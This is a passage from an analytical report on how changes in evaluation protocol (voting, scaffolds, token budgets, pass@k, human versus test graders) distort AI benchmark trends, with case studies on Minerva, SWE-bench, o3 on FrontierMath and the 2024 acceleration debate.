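| 4 | 50.0% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
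| 5 | 62.2% | 76.9% | 78.6% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| 7 | 81.8% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| 8 | 88.1% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

Between years 2 and 3 the published score rises by 28 points. With one sample throughout, it would have risen by 11.

The least-squares line has a slope of 0.68 a year instead of 0.5. The three years with voting fall 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years after the midpoint of the six years, and these distances sum to 4.5. The squared distances of all six years from the midpoint sum to 17.5, so the step of 0.7 adds 0.7 × 4.5/17.5 = 0.18 to the slope.

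Voting raised the series once, by 0.7, but a straight line spreads that step over the six years as extra progress of 0.18 a year. Extending the line adds another 0.18 every year, even though the evaluators keep voting exactly as before. The forecast is therefore too high by 0.1 in year 5, 0.64 in year 8 and 1.0 in year 10.

The error looks small in percentage points because the scores are near 100%, but it is larger when the forecaster predicts dates. The line reaches 95% about a year too early and 99% almost two years too early. The error is larger still if the forecaster applies the same rate to a harder benchmark, on which today's models score 5%. After five years, a slope of 0.68 predicts a single-sample score of 61%, while the true rate gives 39%.

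More data corrects the slope only slowly, and a line fitted to years 0 to 8 still has a slope of 0.605. A forecaster who knows the date of the protocol change can fit years 3 to 5 alone and get 0.5. Without that date, a forecaster might look for a turning point, find a slope of 0.5 up to year 2 and 0.71 from year 2 to year 5, and conclude that progress has permanently sped up.

### A hidden break

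Now suppose evaluators use voting in years 0 to 2 and return to single samples in year 3. A new training method also arrives in year 3 and adds 0.7 to the log-odds of every model from then on, beyond the usual gain of 0.5 a year. The gain from training cancels the loss from dropping voting, so the published scores are 11.9%, 18.2%, 26.9%, 37.8%, 50.0% and 62.2%, exactly on a trend of 0.5 log-odds a year.

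With one sample throughout, the first four scores would have been 6.3%, 10.0%, 15.4% and 37.8%. On that basis, the models improved by 22 points between years 2 and 3, but the published series shows a gain of 11.

No statistical test on the published scores could find this break, because the steadily improving models in the first example get the same scores with one sample throughout. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of the protocol.

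A forecaster who extends this line will still predict later single-sample scores correctly if the new training method was a one-off. But they may conclude that the method had no effect, and they may be too confident in the forecast because they never saw the models suddenly improve.

In practice, a protocol change rarely cancels out progress exactly, and sometimes the change outweighs the progress. A chart that joined o3's AIME 2025 score with Python to GPT-5's score without it would show a decline, although GPT-5 scored higher than o3 both with Python and without it.

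### Record charts

Many charts plot only record scores, so they omit any model that doesn't beat every earlier score. Suppose evaluators in the first example use voting only in year 3. The year 3 model sets a record of 55.0%. The year 4 model is better but scores 50.0% with one sample, so the chart leaves it out. The year 5 model sets the next record at 62.2%. The record has risen by 7 percentage points in two years, while single-sample accuracy has risen by 24.

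The length of the stall is the protocol effect divided by the yearly rate of progress, here 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 years. A more generous protocol causes a longer stall. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 samples from o1 on the 2024 AIME, the score rose from 74% with a single sample to 93%, a gain of 1.5 in log-odds. At 0.5 a year, single-sample scores would need three years to catch up, though on the AIME they rose much faster.

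GSM8k nearly showed a false stall in 2022. Minerva was a better model than PaLM, but its score with greedy decoding would not have appeared on a chart of record scores, because PaLM's record came from voting. Minerva set a record only because Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran it with voting.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified stalled for a few months, partly because released models were catching up with o3, which OpenAI had announced before customers could use it. In a review of a forecasting survey, Epoch AI puts the best score at the end of 2024 at 55.0%, or 71.7% counting o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not beat o3 in February 2025, scoring 62.3%, or 70.3% with a selector. Claude Sonnet 4 did in May, with 72.7%. A chart of record scores would show a jump of almost 17 points and then a rise of one point in five months.

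### Tight budgets

A token limit can hide progress even if evaluators never change it. Suppose an old model can solve 30 of 100 tasks and a new one can solve 60, given enough tokens. All of the old model's solutions fit within the limit, but 20 of the new model's, all on harder tasks, do not. The published score rises from 30% to 40%, a third of the real gain. If evaluators raise the limit two years later, the other 20 points appear all at once, and a reader will probably credit them to whichever model came out that month.

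This is a realistic worry because newer models generally gain more from large budgets, so a once harmless limit can start to matter. For example, some hosts capped output too low for gpt-oss-120b. An evaluator who had used one of them for years with models that wrote short answers could easily have missed the problem.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that hosts ran the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3 model, and that they fix bugs over time. For open models, the newest score on a chart is therefore the most likely to be too low.

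### Reliability and pass@k

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a benchmark on any one attempt, and its successor has a 90% chance. Pass@1 rises by 40 points, but pass@10 rises only from 99.9% to just under 100%, so a chart of pass@10 would show almost no progress.

One remedy is to publish pass^k, the share of problems that a model solves in all k attempts, alongside pass@k. For these two models, pass@3 rises from 87.5% to 99.9%, while pass^3 rises from 12.5% to 72.9%. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced that this software benchmark would report both measures, from three trials per model.

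The choice of k also matters in a dispute over what reinforcement learning does to a model. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. If so, a chart of pass@1 would jump when developers adopt the method, while a chart of pass@k at large k would show no jump and might even fall.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@32. Suppose that in one attempt a model has a 0.5 probability of solving each problem in half of a test and 0.05 in the other half, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.02. Pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 46%, but pass@32 falls from 90% to 74% because 32 samples are now less likely to include a correct answer to a hard problem.

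*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes several answers, eight in this experiment, and GRPO makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong about two-thirds of the time. They then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Answers that are already common get reinforced far more often, and the model's output becomes less varied.

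Three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on GSM8k. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model scored below its starting point on both pass@16 and pass@32, although average pass@1 went up.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The trained model fell behind on GPQA, among other tests, but random guessing on GPQA almost always succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model can score lower on pass@16 merely because its guesses vary less. Even where guessing is harder, grading only final answers rewards variety, because it accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, as it did with some of Minerva's. The MATH-500 result is therefore more convincing. A small DeepSeek model trained on harder problems improved there on pass@1 but fell on pass@16 and pass@32.

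Ba and colleagues also found that training on rewards does not by itself cause the loss. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's parameters, test the altered copies, and move the model towards the changes that scored well. Models trained this way on the same kind of reward improved on average at pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32. They gained less at pass@1 than models trained with GRPO, but scored higher at large k. Ba and colleagues cite a similar result from concurrent work by Hayes and colleagues.

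Other evidence suggests that the effect varies. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR still matched its starting model at pass@10, so reinforcement learning had not harmed performance there. When the AI Security Institute compared generations of leading models, the newer ones solved many tasks that the older ones did not solve in repeated runs. Those models differ in much more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what the method itself contributes. But it does make it unlikely that recent progress at the frontier is only better reliability on problems that models could already sometimes solve.

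Which chart is more useful depends on whether someone can check the answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can use one success in 32 attempts, but most people asking a question get one answer and have to rely on it.

### How much of a difference belongs to the model?

Minerva's MATH scores show why, when the model and the protocol change together, there can be two correct answers to how much of the new score each one explains.

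| | Greedy | Voting | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 points |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 points |
| Gain from the larger model | 19.5 points | 24.9 points | |

The score rises by 36.2 points from the 8B model with greedy decoding to the 540B model with voting. The change of model accounts for 19.5 points (54%) of that rise if we change the model first and then add voting, but 24.9 points (69%) if we add voting first.

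The two figures differ by 5.4 points because voting helps the larger model more. Those points require both changes, and the calculation credits them to whichever change is counted last. Averaging the two orders credits the model with 22.2 points, but this is only a convention. Scores would have risen by 19.5 points if evaluators had always used greedy decoding, and by 24.9 if they had always used voting. Saying that "the model explains 60% of the jump" is therefore incomplete unless the assumed protocol is stated.

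In log-odds, it hardly matters for Minerva whether the model change or voting is counted first, because voting added nearly the same amount at every model size. The model accounts for 1.13 of the total rise of 1.82 in one order and 1.09 in the other. This holds for Minerva on MATH, but not everywhere.

In a counterexample from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 with a plain scaffold that offers only a command line, and again with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

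| | Command line only | Codex CLI | Gain from Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |

The score rises by 17.3 points from nano with the plain scaffold to the full model with Codex CLI. The model accounts for 13.1 of those points if it is changed first, but only 2.6 if the scaffold is changed first. The split is just as unstable in log-odds, where the model accounts for either 0.54 or 0.10 of the total 0.70. Someone who used the plain scaffold would think the full model far better than nano, while someone who used Codex CLI might not think it worth paying for.

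A break can also be partly real. Before Minerva, the best published MATH score was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2. Minerva 540B scored 50.3% with voting, a jump of 43.4 points. Without voting, its greedy score was 33.6%, still 26.7 points above the earlier best. PaLM 540B, the model Minerva was trained from, scored 8.8%, so the extra training produced a large gain even without voting.

But the chart would still exaggerate how sudden the advance was. The 6.9% record was out of date by 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and it scored 19.1%. Minerva with greedy decoding beat that by 14.5 points. The other 12.2 of the 26.7 points came from earlier progress that nobody had published.

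### A protocol effect that grows over time

In the invented series, the protocol added the same amount to the score every year. If its effect grows instead, two evaluators with different protocols can measure different trends even if neither changes theirs.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this by changing only the grader. SWE-bench Verified marks a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs and decide whether to accept each one, without telling them who had written it. The repairs came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model, scaffold and output were the same under both graders, so the scores are paired.

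Reviewers can be inconsistent. When METR resubmitted human repairs that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them. To correct for this, METR divided the maintainers' scores by 0.68. The adjusted scores were still 24.2 points lower than those from the automatic tests, and they rose 9.6 points a year more slowly.

Without the adjustment, the difference in slope is 15.5 points a year. Together, the two differences imply that, after adjustment, scores rose by about 28 points a year when the tests did the grading and about 18 when the maintainers did. Switching from tests to maintainers would therefore have lowered the scores on a chart by roughly ten months of progress.

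The difference in level is solid, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference in slope has a standard error of 5.5, and METR calls it only weak evidence. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. It is reversed for scikit-learn, one of the three projects. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable repairs, because it gave the agents no chance to revise their work after review, which human contributors normally get.

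### Epoch AI's SWE-bench upgrade

Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade changed the scaffold, test environments and token limits together. The models stayed the same, so any difference between a model's old and new scores is almost entirely due to the protocol. The set of tasks may also have contributed, but probably negligibly.

Epoch AI's changelog describes the improvement as significant but doesn't give its size. This still shows that the old setup had been holding scores down. If Epoch AI had added new models to the old chart, every model tested after February would have had an unearned advantage, like the models from year 3 in the invented series.

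Whether the old trend was too steep or too shallow depends on which models gained most under the new protocol, so the direction of the change alone is not enough to tell. If old and new models gained equally in log-odds, the old series had the right slope but the wrong level. If newer models gained more, the old trend was too shallow and understated progress. If older models gained more, it was too steep and overstated progress.

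The old protocol could have made the trend look too steep or too shallow. Better scaffolds tend to help weaker models most, as they did in CAIS's tests, so the old scaffold would have made the trend too steep. Larger token budgets tend to help newer models more, so the old budget would have made it too shallow. Epoch AI changed both at once, so even a complete set of old and new scores would show only their combined effect. The budget may have mattered less, at least after the upgrade, since Epoch AI has seen models reach the new limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

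The most widely quoted figures compare two organisations' results, not two versions of Epoch AI's setup, so they do not measure the upgrade. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an anonymous blog post, gives GPT-5.1 a score of 68% on Epoch AI's scaffold, against the 76.3% OpenAI reported, and attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. But the two organisations' prompts, budgets and sets of tasks may also have differed.

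### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. At the time, no other model had scored above about 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own result on April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* puts that result at about 10%.

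The 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results is too large to be due to chance. With 180 questions in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's, the standard error of the difference is under 4 points. The question set, the model and the budget all differed between the two tests.

The change in question set can explain only part of the drop from 25% to 10%. If the 290 questions included all 180, a model that solved 45 of the 180 (25%) would still score 15.5% on the larger set, even after failing all 110 added questions. To score 10%, o3 would also have had to miss about 16 of those 45, and it is unlikely to have failed every added question in the first place.

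The model also changed between preview and release. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview, called the public o3 "a different model" tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the released version was more optimised for speed and real-world use. Neither statement includes a FrontierMath figure.

The compute budget is the most likely main cause of the gap. OpenAI obtained the 25% with unusually heavy test-time compute, and ARC Prize said every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. BusinessGhana also reports that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. If that figure came from the same preview model and the same 180 questions as the 25%, compute alone could account for the whole gap. The changes in model and questions would then have had little effect or roughly cancelled out.

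Separating the effects of all three changes would require eight scores, one for each combination of two models, two budgets and two question sets. Even those scores might not give a single way to divide the total difference among the changes, because the division can depend on which of the six possible orders they are counted in.

OpenAI's access to the questions raises a separate concern. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. Comparing scores on the 50 hidden problems with scores on the rest would be a fair but weak check, because a score of 25% on 50 questions has a standard error of 6 points. Epoch AI has since revised the benchmark, and its *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions as separate tests.

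The choice of starting score also changes the apparent timing of progress. The forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked 421 people to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. It first listed the current score as 2%, then changed it to 24% because of o3. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

With the December score, the record jumps 22 points in one announcement, then rises 17 over the following year. If Epoch AI's 10% is more comparable to the 2% and the 40.7%, the jump is 8 points and the following year's rise is 31. In log-odds, using the December score gives gains of 2.7 and then 0.8, which looks like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. Using Epoch AI's score gives nearly equal gains of 1.7 and 1.8.

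## Was the 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities a change in models or in how they were run?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. They used many more tokens per question than earlier models. Several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at around the same time. The acceleration was real if better training caused it, but a protocol effect if the extra tokens alone did. The two causes are hard to separate because the training taught the models to use the extra tokens.

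### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures of progress. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The others are the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

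Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that grow steadily steeper. A more flexible curve will nearly always match past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models, measured the error in its predictions over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

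On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and improved two to three times as fast. This result held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. Nobody could have used the two-line fit in mid-2024, because fitting the second line requires a few reasoning models.

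WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. The rules don't by themselves limit how long a model reasons before each attempt, so the WeirdML results don't show what happens at a fixed number of tokens.

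The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI cautions that capabilities in other fields may not have accelerated as much.

The study shows that scores accelerated, but not how much of the acceleration came from the models. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months. The evaluation settings changed too. Epoch AI's index data uses o1's score at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with 64,000 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o answers without extended reasoning.

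### Eight points a year, or six?

Epoch AI has published two other estimates of the acceleration in the ECI.

| | Data to December 2025 | Data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest model | December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Curve | One line that bends | Two separate lines |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Start of the faster rate | April 8, 2024 | First reasoning models, September 2024 |

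The slower rates differ mainly because the two analyses begin at different times. In the older data, the best score rises from 109 in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, which raises the average rate. An analysis that starts with GPT-4 leaves out that rise and gives more weight to the following year, when the best score barely rose. Epoch AI urges caution about index values from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover models from that period.

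The faster rates differ partly because the bent line has to be continuous, so a sudden jump shows up as extra slope, much as it did with the straight line in the invented voting example. The separate lines can show the jump. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line stood at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line at 132.6, a difference of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

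The evidence for a bend is fairly strong, but its size is very uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the older data, the later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one in the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential.

### Did the faster trend begin before reasoning models?

The best estimate of when progress accelerated is April 8, 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, also ends before that release. This looks like strong evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the acceleration.

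Much of the discrepancy comes from the shape of the curve. A continuous line can approximate a jump in September only by starting to climb earlier. If we extend the two separate lines backwards, they meet in early February 2024. This method should therefore produce a bend in roughly the spring even if nothing changed until September.

The older data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but the newer data give 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. Correcting this dating problem by moving the higher score to September and refitting the bent line shifts the bend only from April to May.

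The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence for an early start. In Epoch AI's newer data, the best score among them rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, then 11.1 points to 137.6 by February 2025. A single line through all ten record-setting models gives the published 6 points a year, but a line that starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 gives about 11. Reasoning models improved only about 30% faster than that.

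Both starting points skew the trend. Starting with GPT-4 makes later progress look slow because GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors, while starting with Claude 3 Opus leaves out the long pause before it. The division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imprecise. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counts as a non-reasoning model but was trained partly on the output of a reasoning model.

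METR's time horizons also rose before reasoning models took the lead. In the figures Epoch AI used, the horizon was 8.6 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 29.6 for its October update. Neither Claude model was a reasoning model, yet the update's horizon was longer than o1-preview's 22.2 minutes, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Epoch AI dates the METR acceleration to October 2024, while another analysis of METR's record-setting models put it in February or March. The METR data include too few models to establish whether the acceleration or reasoning models came first.

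The objection is therefore partly right. Progress in non-reasoning models probably did speed up during 2024, but the early date of the bend is weak evidence for that.

### Longer reasoning or a better model?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that much of the progress since 2024 depends on spending more each time a model answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he says that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, and that it brings a smaller improvement at any fixed length.

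Ord tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base model. Epoch AI had run the newer model with several amounts of reasoning and recorded the average output length in tokens. The newer model's scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale. Ord used the line to estimate what the newer model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

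| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The mock AIME consists of practice problems for the AIME contest. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of the MATH benchmark, the longest reasoning took about 30 times as many tokens as the older model used.

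These shares are large, but the gains at equal length, 4 to 9 points, are not small for two models released four months apart. At that rate, the gains would amount to 12 to 27 points a year. However, one pair of models is far too little to establish a yearly rate, and chance alone could account for several points on GPQA Diamond.

The 82% also depends on the order in which we count the changes, as does the split between Minerva's size and voting. Ord changes the model first and then lengthens its reasoning. If we instead raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token limit first, its score would probably change little, because the model normally finishes long before the limit. We would then attribute nearly all the gain to the new model. A fairer test would let the older model use the extra tokens in another way, such as a vote among 30 answers. Judging by Minerva's results, voting might have produced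 part of the 28-point gain without new training.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Berg reached a different split for the same two Claude models. They estimated how much more computation a developer would have needed in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, to match the reasoning model's score without reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training computation for older models in the same family. They found the point on the curve that matched the reasoning model's score and divided the computation at that point by what the non-reasoning model had used.

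Claude's estimated gain was a factor of about 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Roughly half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 3.2, appeared when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on added another factor of about 3.2.

Ho and Berg disagree with Ord partly because they classify extra tokens differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with thinking off. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of that extra text to training, while Ord attributes it to longer reasoning. The two splits also measure different things, and could differ even with identical data, because a given gain in percentage points can correspond to very different amounts of training computation depending on where on the curve it falls.

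Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase of 26%. Ho and Berg expect reasoning training to add less than 20% to training computation for the OpenAI models they studied. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, a 26% increase is consistent with either a shared base model or a modestly improved one.

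The assumption that the base model stayed the same matters less than it seems for separating model improvements from protocol changes. Ord compares two released models at the same answer length, so the gain at equal length belongs to the newer model, whatever produced it. If Anthropic also improved the base model, less of that gain comes from reinforcement learning, but the share of the overall improvement that comes from longer reasoning stays the same.

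### Has the advantage from reasoning kept growing?

Ord's comparison of a non-reasoning model with a reasoning one can help explain a jump in late 2024, but not necessarily the faster climb that followed. If longer reasoning alone explained the speedup from 6 to 14 points a year, the advantage of reasoning models over similar non-reasoning models should have grown by about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 data allow a rough check of this.

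| Reasoning model released | Brief answers | Long reasoning | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o: 129.4 | o1: 142.7 | 13 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 7 |
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 136.2 | 1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | 8 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Instruct: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking: 144.8 | 6 |
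| November 2025 | Kimi K2: 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 146.1 | 6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: 143.6 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 | 15 |

The gap varies between developers but shows no steady growth. Between OpenAI's two pairs, it widened by about 2 points in 16 months, whereas growth of 8 points a year would have added about 11. Models that answer briefly also improved quickly. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 14 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a gain of about 10 points a year.

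This is only a rough check. Most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points, and the models in some pairs came out months apart. GPT-5.5 Instant may not be the same underlying model as GPT-5.5. The brief answers have probably also grown longer, as they did between the two Claude models. Still, longer reasoning seems to explain more of the jump than of the faster climb since then.

Parallel attempts explain little of the climb. Five of the 13 record-setting models on the reasoning line are OpenAI "pro" models, and at least some of these combine several attempts. Removing all five and refitting the line to the records set by the remaining models lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. The pro versions do seem to be growing more important, since the gap between the standard and pro versions was 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5.

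### Are models spending more, or doing larger tasks?

An agent that doubles its time horizon by spending ten times as much is less useful than the horizon alone suggests. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, also by Ord, estimates agents' costs per hour of human work from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's horizon grows as its budget rises.

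Each model's hourly cost at its cheapest point ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their longest horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, but notes that the sample was small and that METR had based its prices for some OpenAI models on o1's.

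In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the cost of running a model can rise either because it completes larger tasks or because it uses more compute relative to the size of the task. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $3, when a person would charge $100. If its successor completes a four-hour task for $12, it costs four times as much but still only 3% of what the person would charge. If the successor needs $120 for the four-hour task, it costs 30%. Only the second improvement depends on spending more relative to the size of the task, and only that kind of progress, if it continues, will eventually make the model more expensive than a person.

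Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the systems that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it.

A later analysis of METR's published runs tested whether higher spending explained the growth in time horizons. For tasks that each model completed near its 50% horizon, the analysis estimated the AI cost from the tokens used and divided it by the cost of human labour. The median ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The analysis also recalculated the horizons with limits on AI spending, and found that since 2024 they had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the cap was a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or absent.

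Its results differ so much from Ord's because Ord divides the budget by the horizon. A budget is the most a model may spend on any one task, and it must cover the longest tasks that affect the estimate. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range on METR's chart requires a budget of more than $10. Ord's figures reflect what an evaluator must be prepared to spend to obtain the published horizon, while the 3% reflects the typical cost of a successful run.

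Counting only successful attempts understates what the models cost to use. At the 50% horizon, a model fails once for every success, on average. Someone who keeps retrying therefore pays 6% of the human cost per completed task if a failure costs as much as a success, and 33% if it costs ten times as much. Both figures are well below the cost of human labour, but they leave out the work of checking which attempts succeeded. The cost estimates also assume an even split between input and output tokens, and METR used different scaffolds for different models.

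The capped trend begins in 2024, so it doesn't show whether progress at a fixed relative cost was slower before then. In the data Epoch AI used, the uncapped horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-3 in 2020 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. A doubling time of three months under a tight cap suggests a real acceleration, but a proper test would apply the same caps to the older models.

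Greenblatt's distinction helps with METR's horizons, because newer models attempt longer tasks, but not with MATH Level 5 or the AIME, where the questions stay the same. A model that uses 30 times as many tokens on the same question is using more relative to the size of the task, so Ord's split for Claude and the steady 3% on METR's tasks can both be right.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times as much computation per answer takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If so, developers will soon find further training too expensive, and most new gains will have to come from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall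 at 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a score that costs 30 times more because of long reasoning would return to the original price in about one and a half to two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition, so the number of tokens needed has not necessarily fallen as fast.

### Could the benchmarks themselves have caused the break?

Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that the acceleration may come from new benchmarks rather than from better models or longer reasoning. Around 2024, researchers introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. These benchmarks also discriminate more sharply between models, so a small improvement in ability produces a large rise in the score. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward were about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones in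 the ECI's calculations.

METR's tasks have a similar division. The easiest quarter or so are single software actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60%. Steadily improving models could therefore see their scores rise faster as they moved from single actions to projects. Lewis observes that METR scores do rise faster near this boundary, and concludes that the ECI and METR's horizons may share a distortion and so may not confirm each other.

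Sharper benchmarks alone do not distort the index, because the ECI estimates how sharply each benchmark discriminates and corrects for it. A score that rises twice as fast on a benchmark twice as sharp counts as the same gain in ability. The distortion arises only if this correction fails, for instance because the new benchmarks reward a narrower set of skills. Lewis acknowledges that the data are as consistent with a correct index as with a distorted one, and calls the analysis "far from conclusive".

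Benchmarks whose questions stayed the same provide a more direct test, because new benchmarks cannot explain gains on them. Between the two Claude models, scores rose by 34 points on MATH Level 5, 24 on GPQA Diamond and 49 on the mock AIME. Ho and Berg also found that reasoning models scored far above the slow trend of non-reasoning models on the mock AIME.

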